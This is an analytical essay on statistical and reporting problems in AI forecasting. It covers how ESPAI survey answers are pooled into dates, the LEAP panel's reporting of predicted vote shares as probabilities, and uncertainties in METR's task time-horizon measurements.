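Adamczewski prefers a different measure of error, the log loss. For a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q*, it is −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]. As *q* approaches 1, the loss grows without limit unless *p* is also 1, so it heavily penalizes a curve that turns a stated 90% into near-certainty.

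He also replaced the gamma curves with curves of his own design, which pass through all three points exactly, and tried several standard families. Nothing he tried changed the pooled result much. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why, but averaging explains part of it. If 15% of the curves were ten percentage points too high in some year, and the rest were correct, the mean for that year would be only 1.5 points too high.

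That is reassuring about the fitting, but less so about the FAOL date. People who got the fixed-years version of the FAOL question gave median probabilities of 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A gamma curve fitted to those three answers reaches 50% after roughly 150 years, but nobody in that group gave an answer for any year after 2073. The published FAOL date of 2116 therefore depends partly on how smooth curves continue beyond the last answer. Different families of curve may well continue in much the same way, but their agreement doesn't show what the respondents would have said. The HLMI date of 2047 is more reliable because it falls within the range that the questions covered.

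### Mean or median

Suppose three experts put the chance of HLMI by a certain year at 0%, 2% and 60%. The mean is about 21% and the median is 2%. If the third expert answered 5% instead, the mean would drop to about 2% and the median would stay at 2%. Suppose that for a much later year the three answers are 40%, 95% and 100%. The mean is about 78% and the median is 95%.

Adamczewski saw this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so it is steeper and looks more confident. The effect is strongest for FAOL. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents' curves give very low probabilities, and a minority with high ones pulls up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, the curves cluster near 0% and near 100%. By 2500, most are close to 100%, and the remaining lower ones pull down the mean.

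The mean is the probability you would get, on average, by adopting the forecast of a randomly chosen respondent. It reflects minority views, but also careless answers. The median is less affected by careless answers, but it can also ignore minority views. For the three experts above, it would be 2% whether the most optimistic one said 3% or 100%.

Taking a plain average of years instead of probabilities is useless here. Among people who had to name a year for FAOL, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The group had roughly 387 members, so three answers of "never", entered as 100 million years each, would account for nearly all of that mean.

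The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over years. Adamczewski chose it for this reason alone. He suspected that the equivalence was a theorem but had no proof. The proof is short for an odd number of people with steadily rising curves. Suppose the median probability for 2073 is 50%. Then at least half of the people give 2073 a probability of 50% or more, so their curves reach 50% in that year or earlier. At least half give it 50% or less, so their curves reach 50% in that year or later. The median year for 50% is therefore 2073. With an even number of people, the median is the midpoint between two values and the two methods can give slightly different curves, but this hardly matters with hundreds of people.

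Zhang and colleagues pooled their 2019 survey another way. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then took the median of the shapes and, separately, the median of the scales. They cite forecasting research in which this gave more accurate results. But it can go wrong because the median shape and the median scale needn't come from the same person. A gamma curve's average wait is its shape times its scale, so if three people have shapes of 1, 10 and 10 and scales of 40, 4 and 40, they expect to wait 40, 40 and 400 years. The pooled curve has shape 10 and scale 40, so its average wait is 400 years, although two of the three people expected 40.

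Zhang and colleagues had planned to use the mean of probabilities but later switched to the new method. They disclosed the change and also ran the original analysis. For the 2019 data, the two methods gave nearly the same 50% year, but the new one produced a steeper curve. They attribute this partly to the gamma family, which always approaches 100% eventually and so cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

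### The geometric mean of odds

Forecasters often recommend a method that gives extreme answers more weight. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. It then takes the geometric mean, by multiplying the *n* odds together and taking the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability.

Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two pairs of forecasts. For 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. A forecast of 0.1% is a much stronger claim than one of 1%, and only the geometric mean of odds reflects that.

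When answers are pooled by multiplying their odds, a single answer of 0% has odds of zero and forces the pooled probability to zero, however many other people disagree. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined.

Such answers are common in ESPAI. At least half of the people asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years said 0%, and more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople said 100% for 50 years ahead. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. This happens sooner near 100%, because a computer can store a number like 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ up to 1.

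The usual fix is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the replacement value. For the experts who said 0%, 2% and 60%, changing the 0% to 1% gives a pooled probability of about 6%. Changing it to 0.1% gives 3%, and to one in a million gives 0.3%. Adamczewski rejected the method for headline results because of this.

He did use it to show how strongly the ordinary mean discounts extreme views. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean roughly matches a geometric version that treats every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. He finds this excessive, since the survey asks people for the years in which they would give 10% and 90%. Whether extreme answers deserve more weight depends on what people mean by them. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* doubted that anyone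 would write 100% to mean something like 90%, and concluded that the respondents were overconfident, in which case discounting their answers is reasonable.

### What the choices do to the dates

Besides changing the curves and the pooling, Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. His results, next to those of the original method, are:

| Calculation | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
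|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, exact-fit curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last row differs from the first in three ways. For either question alone, Adamczewski's curves and pooling give almost the same 50% year as the original method, so most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from adding the occupations question.

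The 80% column shows the effect of the pooling method. With the mean, any mixture of the two questions would have to reach 80% between 2110 and 2843. The median reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either question does under the original method. FAOL takes until 2843 with the mean because a minority whose curves stay low for centuries can hold the average under 80%, which a minority can't do to the median.

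Adamczewski has high confidence in the exact-fit curves, which change almost nothing, moderate confidence in combining the two questions, and "very low" confidence in using the median. Instead of giving only the 50% year, he suggests saying that experts find full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Two dates convey uncertainty better than one, but the 20% and 80% dates depend most on the median, the choice he is least confident in. Under the original method, those dates are 79 years apart for HLMI. In his combined forecast they are only 55 years apart, even though he has added a second group of people who disagree with the first.

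Adamczewski is most confident about showing how widely the respondents differ. The earlier graphs had a shaded band for the 95% confidence interval of the mean and a random selection of individual curves. The band is narrow because the sample is large, and a casual reader could mistake it for agreement among experts. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph, so he shades the middle half of the curves. This band runs from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

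### Whether to combine tasks and occupations

The argument for combining the two questions is that their definitions make them look like two wordings of one question. Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, which also give very different dates. Adamczewski argues that anyone who objects in principle to pooling across wordings should object to that too. He also thinks separate results let readers pick whichever date they like. He found few articles that quoted either date, and nearly all of them gave only the HLMI date.

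AI Impacts had some sympathy with this view before the reanalysis. When it first reported the 2022 results, it hadn't yet analysed the occupations data. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warned that the HLMI date was therefore likely to be earlier than an overall estimate from the survey. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which announced the results, Grace (2022) wrote that the forecast "biasedly" left out the question about occupations.

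But the two questions came with different assumptions, and respondents may have understood them to mean different things. If so, 2073 combines answers about different events. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions, by contrast, at least share a definition.

Another problem is that the combined year depends on how the two groups are weighted. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so Adamczewski drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until the two groups counted equally. Equal weight is a natural choice, but nothing in the data supports it over any other. If every HLMI respondent had said 2047 and every FAOL respondent 2116, the combined median would be 2047 with slightly more weight on HLMI and 2116 with slightly more on FAOL. Real answers overlap a great deal, so the weights have a smaller effect.

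It is better, by default, to report both questions side by side with their definitions. A combined figure is useful as a warning to anyone who quotes 2047 alone as the date when machines could take over all human work, but it is harder to defend as an estimate because nobody knows why the two questions get such different answers. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that one could call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree, and if it is unstable, averaging the answers doesn't fix that.

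The journal version of the 2023 results, published in October 2025, kept the original method and the separate dates. Grace and colleagues had registered their analysis in advance, which is a good reason not to change the main result afterwards. Someone who picks a method after seeing the results of each one can end up, even unintentionally, with the year they prefer.

### Several years for one survey

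Readers who compare publications will find different years for the same wave:

| Wave and milestone | Years in print for a 50% chance | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, HLMI | 2061, 2058, 2057 | 2058 comes from another pooling method; 2057 is unexplained |
| 2016, FAOL | 2138, 2136 | apparently rounding |
| 2022, HLMI | 2059, 2060 | changes to code and data cleaning |
| 2023, FAOL | 2116, 2110 | unexplained |

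For 2016, the original result was 45 years, or 2061. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 by running the same answers through their median-of-parameters method, to compare them fairly with their own survey. The third figure, 2057, is in the original paper, where Grace and colleagues compare their respondents with those of a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Walsh's AI experts had a median of 2061, the same as Grace and colleagues' headline year. A footnote there mentions a "difference in medians", so 2057 may be the median of the individual 50% years and not the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%.

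The 2017 paper gives the FAOL wait as 122 years in its text and rounds it to 120 in its abstract. Counting from 2016, these give the two FAOL dates, 2138 and 2136, so the 2136 in the later ESPAI paper probably comes from the abstract.

For 2022, AI Impacts first reported a wait of 36.6 years, which gives 2059. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues changed this to 2060 and explained in a footnote that small code changes and better data cleaning had shifted the result. Elsewhere in the preprint, they still list the 2022 wait as 37 years, which would give 2059 if counted from 2022.

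The first report on the 2022 wave also said that the timeline had shortened by about eight years since 2016. That figure is the change in the wait between the survey and the predicted date, which fell from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the two surveys, so the predicted date moved only two years earlier.

The difference between 2116 and 2110 is harder to trace. Adamczewski quotes 2116 from the paper but has 2110 in the table, in a row that is supposed to show the original method. New code may clean the data or fit the curves slightly differently. The FAOL curve rises slowly, from 20% to 50% in 59 years, or about half a percentage point a year, and then flattens. So a change of three points or less in the pooled probability would move the 50% date by six years.

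These differences matter little for planning, but they can mislead someone looking for a trend. A reader who uses 2058 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for the 2022 survey would conclude that researchers had become slightly more pessimistic, while one who uses 2061 and 2059 would conclude that they had become slightly more optimistic.

### Running the calculation again

Before the reanalysis, an outsider would have struggled to check any of these figures. The original code was a set of Jupyter notebooks, which mix blocks of code with notes and results. A user can run the blocks in any order, but a later block may depend on what an earlier one did to the data. According to Adamczewski, someone had to run these by hand in a particular order that nobody had written down. Running a cleaning step too late could change the result without producing an error message.

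Using the written descriptions instead could introduce errors. Grace and colleagues report that the 2016 fixed-years questions used horizons of 10, 25 and 50 years. Zhang and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, give 10, 20 and 40 for the HLMI question, as do the later ESPAI papers. Anyone who rebuilt the 2016 forecast from Grace and colleagues' paper alone would have attached two of the three answers to the wrong years.

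Adamczewski wrote new code in Python, with automatic tests and settings that let users change the curves, the error measure or the pooling. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites anyone to run their own analysis with it. Everything is open except the exact-fit curves, which rely on proprietary mathematics and come from a paid service. The project includes saved copies of the service's output, so users can reproduce Adamczewski's results for free, but fitting these curves to a new survey would require the service. Gamma curves give nearly the same pooled forecast, so a researcher could use them instead. AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future waves.

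## An expert panel whose predicted vote shares were reported as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month, whereas each wave of ESPAI goes to a new set of researchers. LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. The first surveys went to 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing.

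The first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), covered three rounds of questions. Experts disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. The institute's announcement of the report twice cited a result about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The number was correct, but it was the vote share the experts had predicted, and the report presented it as a probability.

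### The question and the sentence

Panelists read long descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Here are some of the abilities in each, with the average expert's forecast:

| Scenario | Freelance programming | Novels | Household robots | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles about half of one-day jobs | need heavy human rewriting | load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | 28% |
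| Moderate | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | publishable after normal editing | load one in any US home as fast as most people | about 49% |
| Rapid | no human freelancer outperforms AI | good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world | 23% |

The 49% is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures from 100%. An ability counted if an AI system could do the work about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost, whether or not anyone used the system.

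The panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". They were not asked how likely each scenario was. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", but the institute's announcement said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress, and the report made much the same claim.

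### Shares of votes and chances of winning

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, used the 2020 US election to explain the difference between a predicted vote share and a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote didn't mean he had a 55% chance of winning. The chance depends on how far off the forecast might be. If there are two candidates and the forecast errors follow a bell curve, a candidate with a predicted 55% of the vote has about a 95% chance of winning when the standard deviation is three percentage points, and about a 69% chance when it is ten. A candidate with a predicted 23% has almost no chance in either case.

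The LEAP vote differs from an election because all the voters will be judging the same AI systems. If progress has obviously been rapid, most of them should say so. Let *p* be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would vote "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share that would do so if it weren't. The panelist should expect the share voting "rapid" to be *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

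This equals *p* if the whole panel recognises rapid progress when it happens and nobody reports it when it doesn't. Otherwise, the two numbers coincide only if the mistaken votes cancel out. For a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, they would cancel if 90% of the panel recognised it and 3% saw it where it didn't exist. Under other assumptions, the same predicted share implies quite different beliefs:

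| Vote "rapid" if progress is rapid | Vote "rapid" if it isn't | Belief implied by a predicted share of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 19% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

All this assumes that panelists report an average over the possible outcomes, which isn't the obvious thing to do. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since the question was asked. The percentage will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 49% might answer 0%, and someone who puts it at 51% might answer 100%.

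In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal used an imaginary panel of 57 people to show that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If 49 would vote "rapid" if progress were rapid and 11 if it were not, a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should expect about 20 votes, or 35%. That is the best answer under the institute's rule, which scores forecasts by the square of the error. If it scored them by the size of the error, the best answer would be 11 votes, or about 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The article once gives 13 instead of 11, but the results only work with 11.

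### From the first complaint to the new wording

Yarrow Bouchard posted the criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 November 2025. At first it concerned only the choice of scenarios, but later that day Bouchard added that the institute was presenting the results as probabilities. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, agreed that the report's summary was slightly inaccurate but didn't think it mattered much.

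Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied on 17 November. Murphy defended asking about votes on the grounds that it gives the institute something to score. Anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. Murphy conceded that the report should have used the words "best matching" when it gave the results, and promised to explain that the results relied on a future vote. Murphy still thought it fair to call the results probabilities that a scenario would match reality best.

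That left the larger error in place, which Bouchard explained more fully on 20 November. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure should both answer 30%, so the answer doesn't reveal how confident either of them is.

David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the survey, had been using the result to argue that Bouchard's forecast differed greatly from expert opinion. In a comment under Bouchard's post, Mathers admitted misreading the question as one about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, and largely withdrew the argument.

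Bouchard tried several times to persuade the institute, then left the matter to titotal, who raised it with Murphy and a colleague, Ezra Karger. By 2 December the report said that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The institute had also changed its announcement, though uncorrected copies are still in circulation.

In an analysis published a few days later, titotal found that the report had mixed up three questions. The panelists had predicted a share of votes. A footnote described their answers as the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, and the main text treated them as the chance of rapid progress itself. The three differ even for a perfectly logical panelist. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks "rapid" would win the vote 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it weren't. The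 chance of "rapid" winning is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

The new sentence describes the question correctly but doesn't show which question panelists thought they were answering. The scenarios took up about three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what panelists had to predict. If the report's authors confused the three questions, some panelists probably did too, as Mathers certainly had. The institute had already excluded a question about students' use of AI from its analysis because too many people misunderstood it, and there is a case for excluding this one too.

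Karger objected that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. That seems right about the contrast between the experts and the leaders of AI companies, several of whom expected human-level or superhuman AI by 2029 at the latest. The average expert's real probability of rapid progress was well short of that, whether it was 6% or 33%. But readers can't get the probability itself from this question.

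Karger also argued that it is useful to ask panelists to predict their colleagues' votes. A stubborn panelist who will vote "rapid" whatever happens may still make an informative forecast of everyone else's votes. But, as titotal replied, a single forecast mixes a panelist's view of AI with their view of the panel. A panelist may predict a 50% chance of a "rapid" result because they think AI could go either way, or because they think the voters might as well be choosing at random. The article suggests asking directly for the chance of each scenario, and adding at least one question about the votes so that the institute can score the answers.

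### Results the error leaves alone

Only one of the report's 18 questions had this error, although two others also asked about percentages of the panel and may be worth checking. Most of the rest asked for ordinary quantities or probabilities. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030. Murphy and colleagues also report that the median expert, when asked for a probability, gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics.

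Aside from the reporting error, most panelists underestimated how well AI models would do on benchmarks in the near term, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the panel's survey of November and December 2025.

### Whether "slow" progress is slow

Bouchard's original complaint remains unresolved. The panelists had no option in which AI hardly improves, and in Bouchard's view even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. If the lowest option is ambitious but labeled "slow", people may take it as the least they should expect.

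Murphy and Tereick answered that panelists had to choose the best match, so a world with even less progress would count as slow. Some panelists thought that the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. Their answer deals with the missing option but not with the possible influence of the descriptions. Tereick argued that the panel would have put more weight on "slow" if it had found the scenario so demanding. Bouchard replied that a high figure for "slow" could equally have been used as proof that the wording did no harm. To test whether the wording influenced panelists, the institute would have to give different versions of the descriptions to different people.

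That test is worth running because wording moved ESPAI's dates by decades. Bouchard also cites an earlier survey by the institute, in which people who answered in percentages gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100, while those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Murphy thought this had more to do with the difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities than with how questions are phrased, but said that LEAP was testing for both effects.

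Whether the slow scenario is too ambitious depends on the part. The programming part no longer looks ambitious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR estimated in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three hours. Bouchard has a stronger case on household robots, pointing out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable, general-purpose one until mid-2032. But that is a stricter standard than the slow scenario sets, since its robot is slower than most people and sometimes needs help. The panelists were also judging overall fit, so they could choose "slow" without expecting everything in it.

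### The panel's dates for AGI

In April and May 2026, the panel answered a question about AGI that avoided the earlier confusion between predicted vote shares and probabilities. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in the same announcement uses a higher standard, beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. People who quote the result should use the definition in the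 main text.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it did. The median superforecaster gave the same chance, with a median year of 2047.

The condition makes these dates earlier than an ordinary 50% date. If there is an 80% chance of agreement this century, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065, which makes 20% and 60% overall. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits the condition and gives a date about seven years too early.

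The superforecasters' date of 2047 is also ESPAI's date for HLMI. The match shouldn't count as corroboration, because HLMI includes physical tasks and ESPAI's date doesn't assume that HLMI will arrive this century.

### Checks in a related study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about AI and the US economy that several people behind LEAP worked on. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and used the same three scenarios as LEAP, but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would choose each one most often. Economists gave "rapid" 14.0% on average, compared with 23% in LEAP. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording, because the respondents were different people, answered at a different time and had seen LEAP's earlier results. The paper's introduction still describes the answers as probabilities that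 the world will end up in each scenario, which is again not quite what the respondents gave.

The study is more careful about contradictions within a person's answers. Each respondent forecast economic growth, for example, both overall and under each scenario. Someone who expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 3% with moderate and 4% with rapid can't consistently expect 5% overall. Karger and colleagues emailed people whose answers failed this or other checks and invited them to revise them, but told them to keep any forecast they really meant. If someone's overall forecast still lay outside the range of their forecasts for the three scenarios, the researchers dropped that person's forecasts for that outcome.

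This removed many of the public's answers. The main growth chart uses answers from 261 of the 401 members of the public who took part, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. The results hardly changed. Economists' median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. Checks like these would not have caught LEAP's error, because three vote shares add up to 100%, as three probabilities do.

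The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed the survey, which took about eight hours. Of the economists in the final sample, 60% were in Europe, compared with 41% of those in the original pool. Only 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the pool. The researchers therefore gave more weight to underrepresented groups.

The weights made little difference to forecasts of growth to 2030, but they had more effect on forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050 if progress is rapid. Economists' median forecast for that share was 58% without the weights and 55% with them. The current figure is about 62%, so the weights increase the predicted fall from roughly four points to seven. The 55% figure appears in the paper's abstract. Karger and colleagues say in one place that reweighting has "minimal effects" and in another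 that the differences for this outcome are "moderate-to-large". The second description is better, and readers can check it in the appendix, which gives the results with and without the weights.

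## METR's task-length data and the forecasts built on it

Unlike ESPAI and LEAP, METR's time horizons don't rely on respondents who could misread a question, but in 2026 METR changed its tasks twice and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. During the same year, the AI Futures Project, which uses the data, moved its forecasts by a year or more.

### From human times to a curve

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with about 170 tasks. Version 1.1, which METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

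To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary mean would be two and a half. For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, METR relies on an expert's estimate. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors concedes that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. The same author adds that using the ordinary mean would raise average times by about 25%, and that top engineers would have been faster than the people METR hired. These choices are defensible, and if METR makes them consistently, they affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon.

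Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its passes and failures. In the version that METR set out in March 2026, the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when *t* = *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives a horizon of *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*) for any success rate *p*, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

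With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours if the slope is 0.6 and 3 hours if the slope is 1. The two curves give these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 20% |

The lower slope is realistic. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of almost exactly 0.6. The two horizons aren't separate measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can even have a shorter 80% horizon as a result, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

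A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Version 1.1 and the penalty term

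In January 2026 METR moved from version 1.0 to version 1.1, keeping the method but enlarging the set of tasks. This was sensible, because models could already do most of the old tasks, but it also changed the trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the seven AI models in his sample that had results on both versions. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of two on the old version differed, on average, by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If that held across the whole range, a seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months without any change in the AI models. The size of the effect is uncertain because the sample is so small, and Costa's 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 6.9 months.

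METR changed the tasks by choice, but on 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The procedure should have picked the *h* and *β* that made the observed passes and failures most probable. Instead it maximised ten times the logarithm of that probability, minus a penalty of *β*². The penalty was larger for steeper curves, so every fitted curve came out shallower than the data supported.

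A small change in slope can move a strong model's 50% horizon by hours. Suppose the results establish that a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 1.2 hours. Its 50% horizon is about 10 hours if the slope is 0.65 and about 12 hours if the slope is 0.60. A model that passes most of the suite has few failures on long tasks to constrain that end of the curve, so the 50% point moves to a longer task length as the curve flattens.

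Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 14.5 hours before the correction and about 12 after it, a fall of 17%. The penalty had tended to shorten weak models' 50% horizons, so it made old models look slightly worse and new ones noticeably better, which exaggerated the growth between them. The 80% horizons had generally been too short, so the correction raised the best models' 80% horizons while lowering their 50% horizons.

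### Choices METR could have made differently

Having found one mistake, METR looked for others and tried a range of alternatives that seemed equally reasonable. The effects on recent models were:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another type of curve | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | usually within 5–10%; down 40% for Opus 4.6 | mostly down |
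| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% | little change |
| Correction for noise in the human times | down by perhaps 30% (0–60%) | up by perhaps 20% (0–50%) |
| No reduced weight for large task families | changes under 10% | changes under 10% |

The curve matters because AI models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. Under a logistic curve, this should almost never happen, so the fitted curve flattens to accommodate the failures. METR demonstrated the problem by redoing the fit as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

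One remedy is to give all AI models the same slope. METR tested its alternatives by hiding a family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results, and the shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's standard method on eleven of twelve measures. The shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. The familiar 12-hour figure comes from the standard method, which METR found slightly worse at prediction, though the lower figure is well within the published margin of error.

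About 15% of the suite is public, and a developer could train a model on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. Leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks, all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. Both figures are therefore legitimate, and the gap between them shows that a few tasks can change the estimate substantially.

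METR is least sure about the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' guesses fall within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Its rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes.

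Another correction would instead lengthen the horizons. METR ignores the times of people who gave up or failed, although someone who fails after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) counted those attempts in a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and got horizons 28–47% longer. METR had left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Better human times therefore might not lower the horizons.

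ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons, with every variation changing it by less than 10%. That makes sense, because an error that lengthens all tasks by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. An error that grows with task length would affect it, but nobody outside METR can test for that without more data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take relative to the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the published trend.

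Nguyen and Fithian question the scale itself. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A series of models with steadily growing ability would move through the flat stretch quickly, and a forecaster who fitted a trend there would overestimate later progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

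### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, it had too few of the latter. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, noted this range in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), two days after the penalty was removed, and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. That spring, the newsletter Understanding AI quoted David Rein, also of METR, as saying that the description "extremely noisy" was meant seriously.

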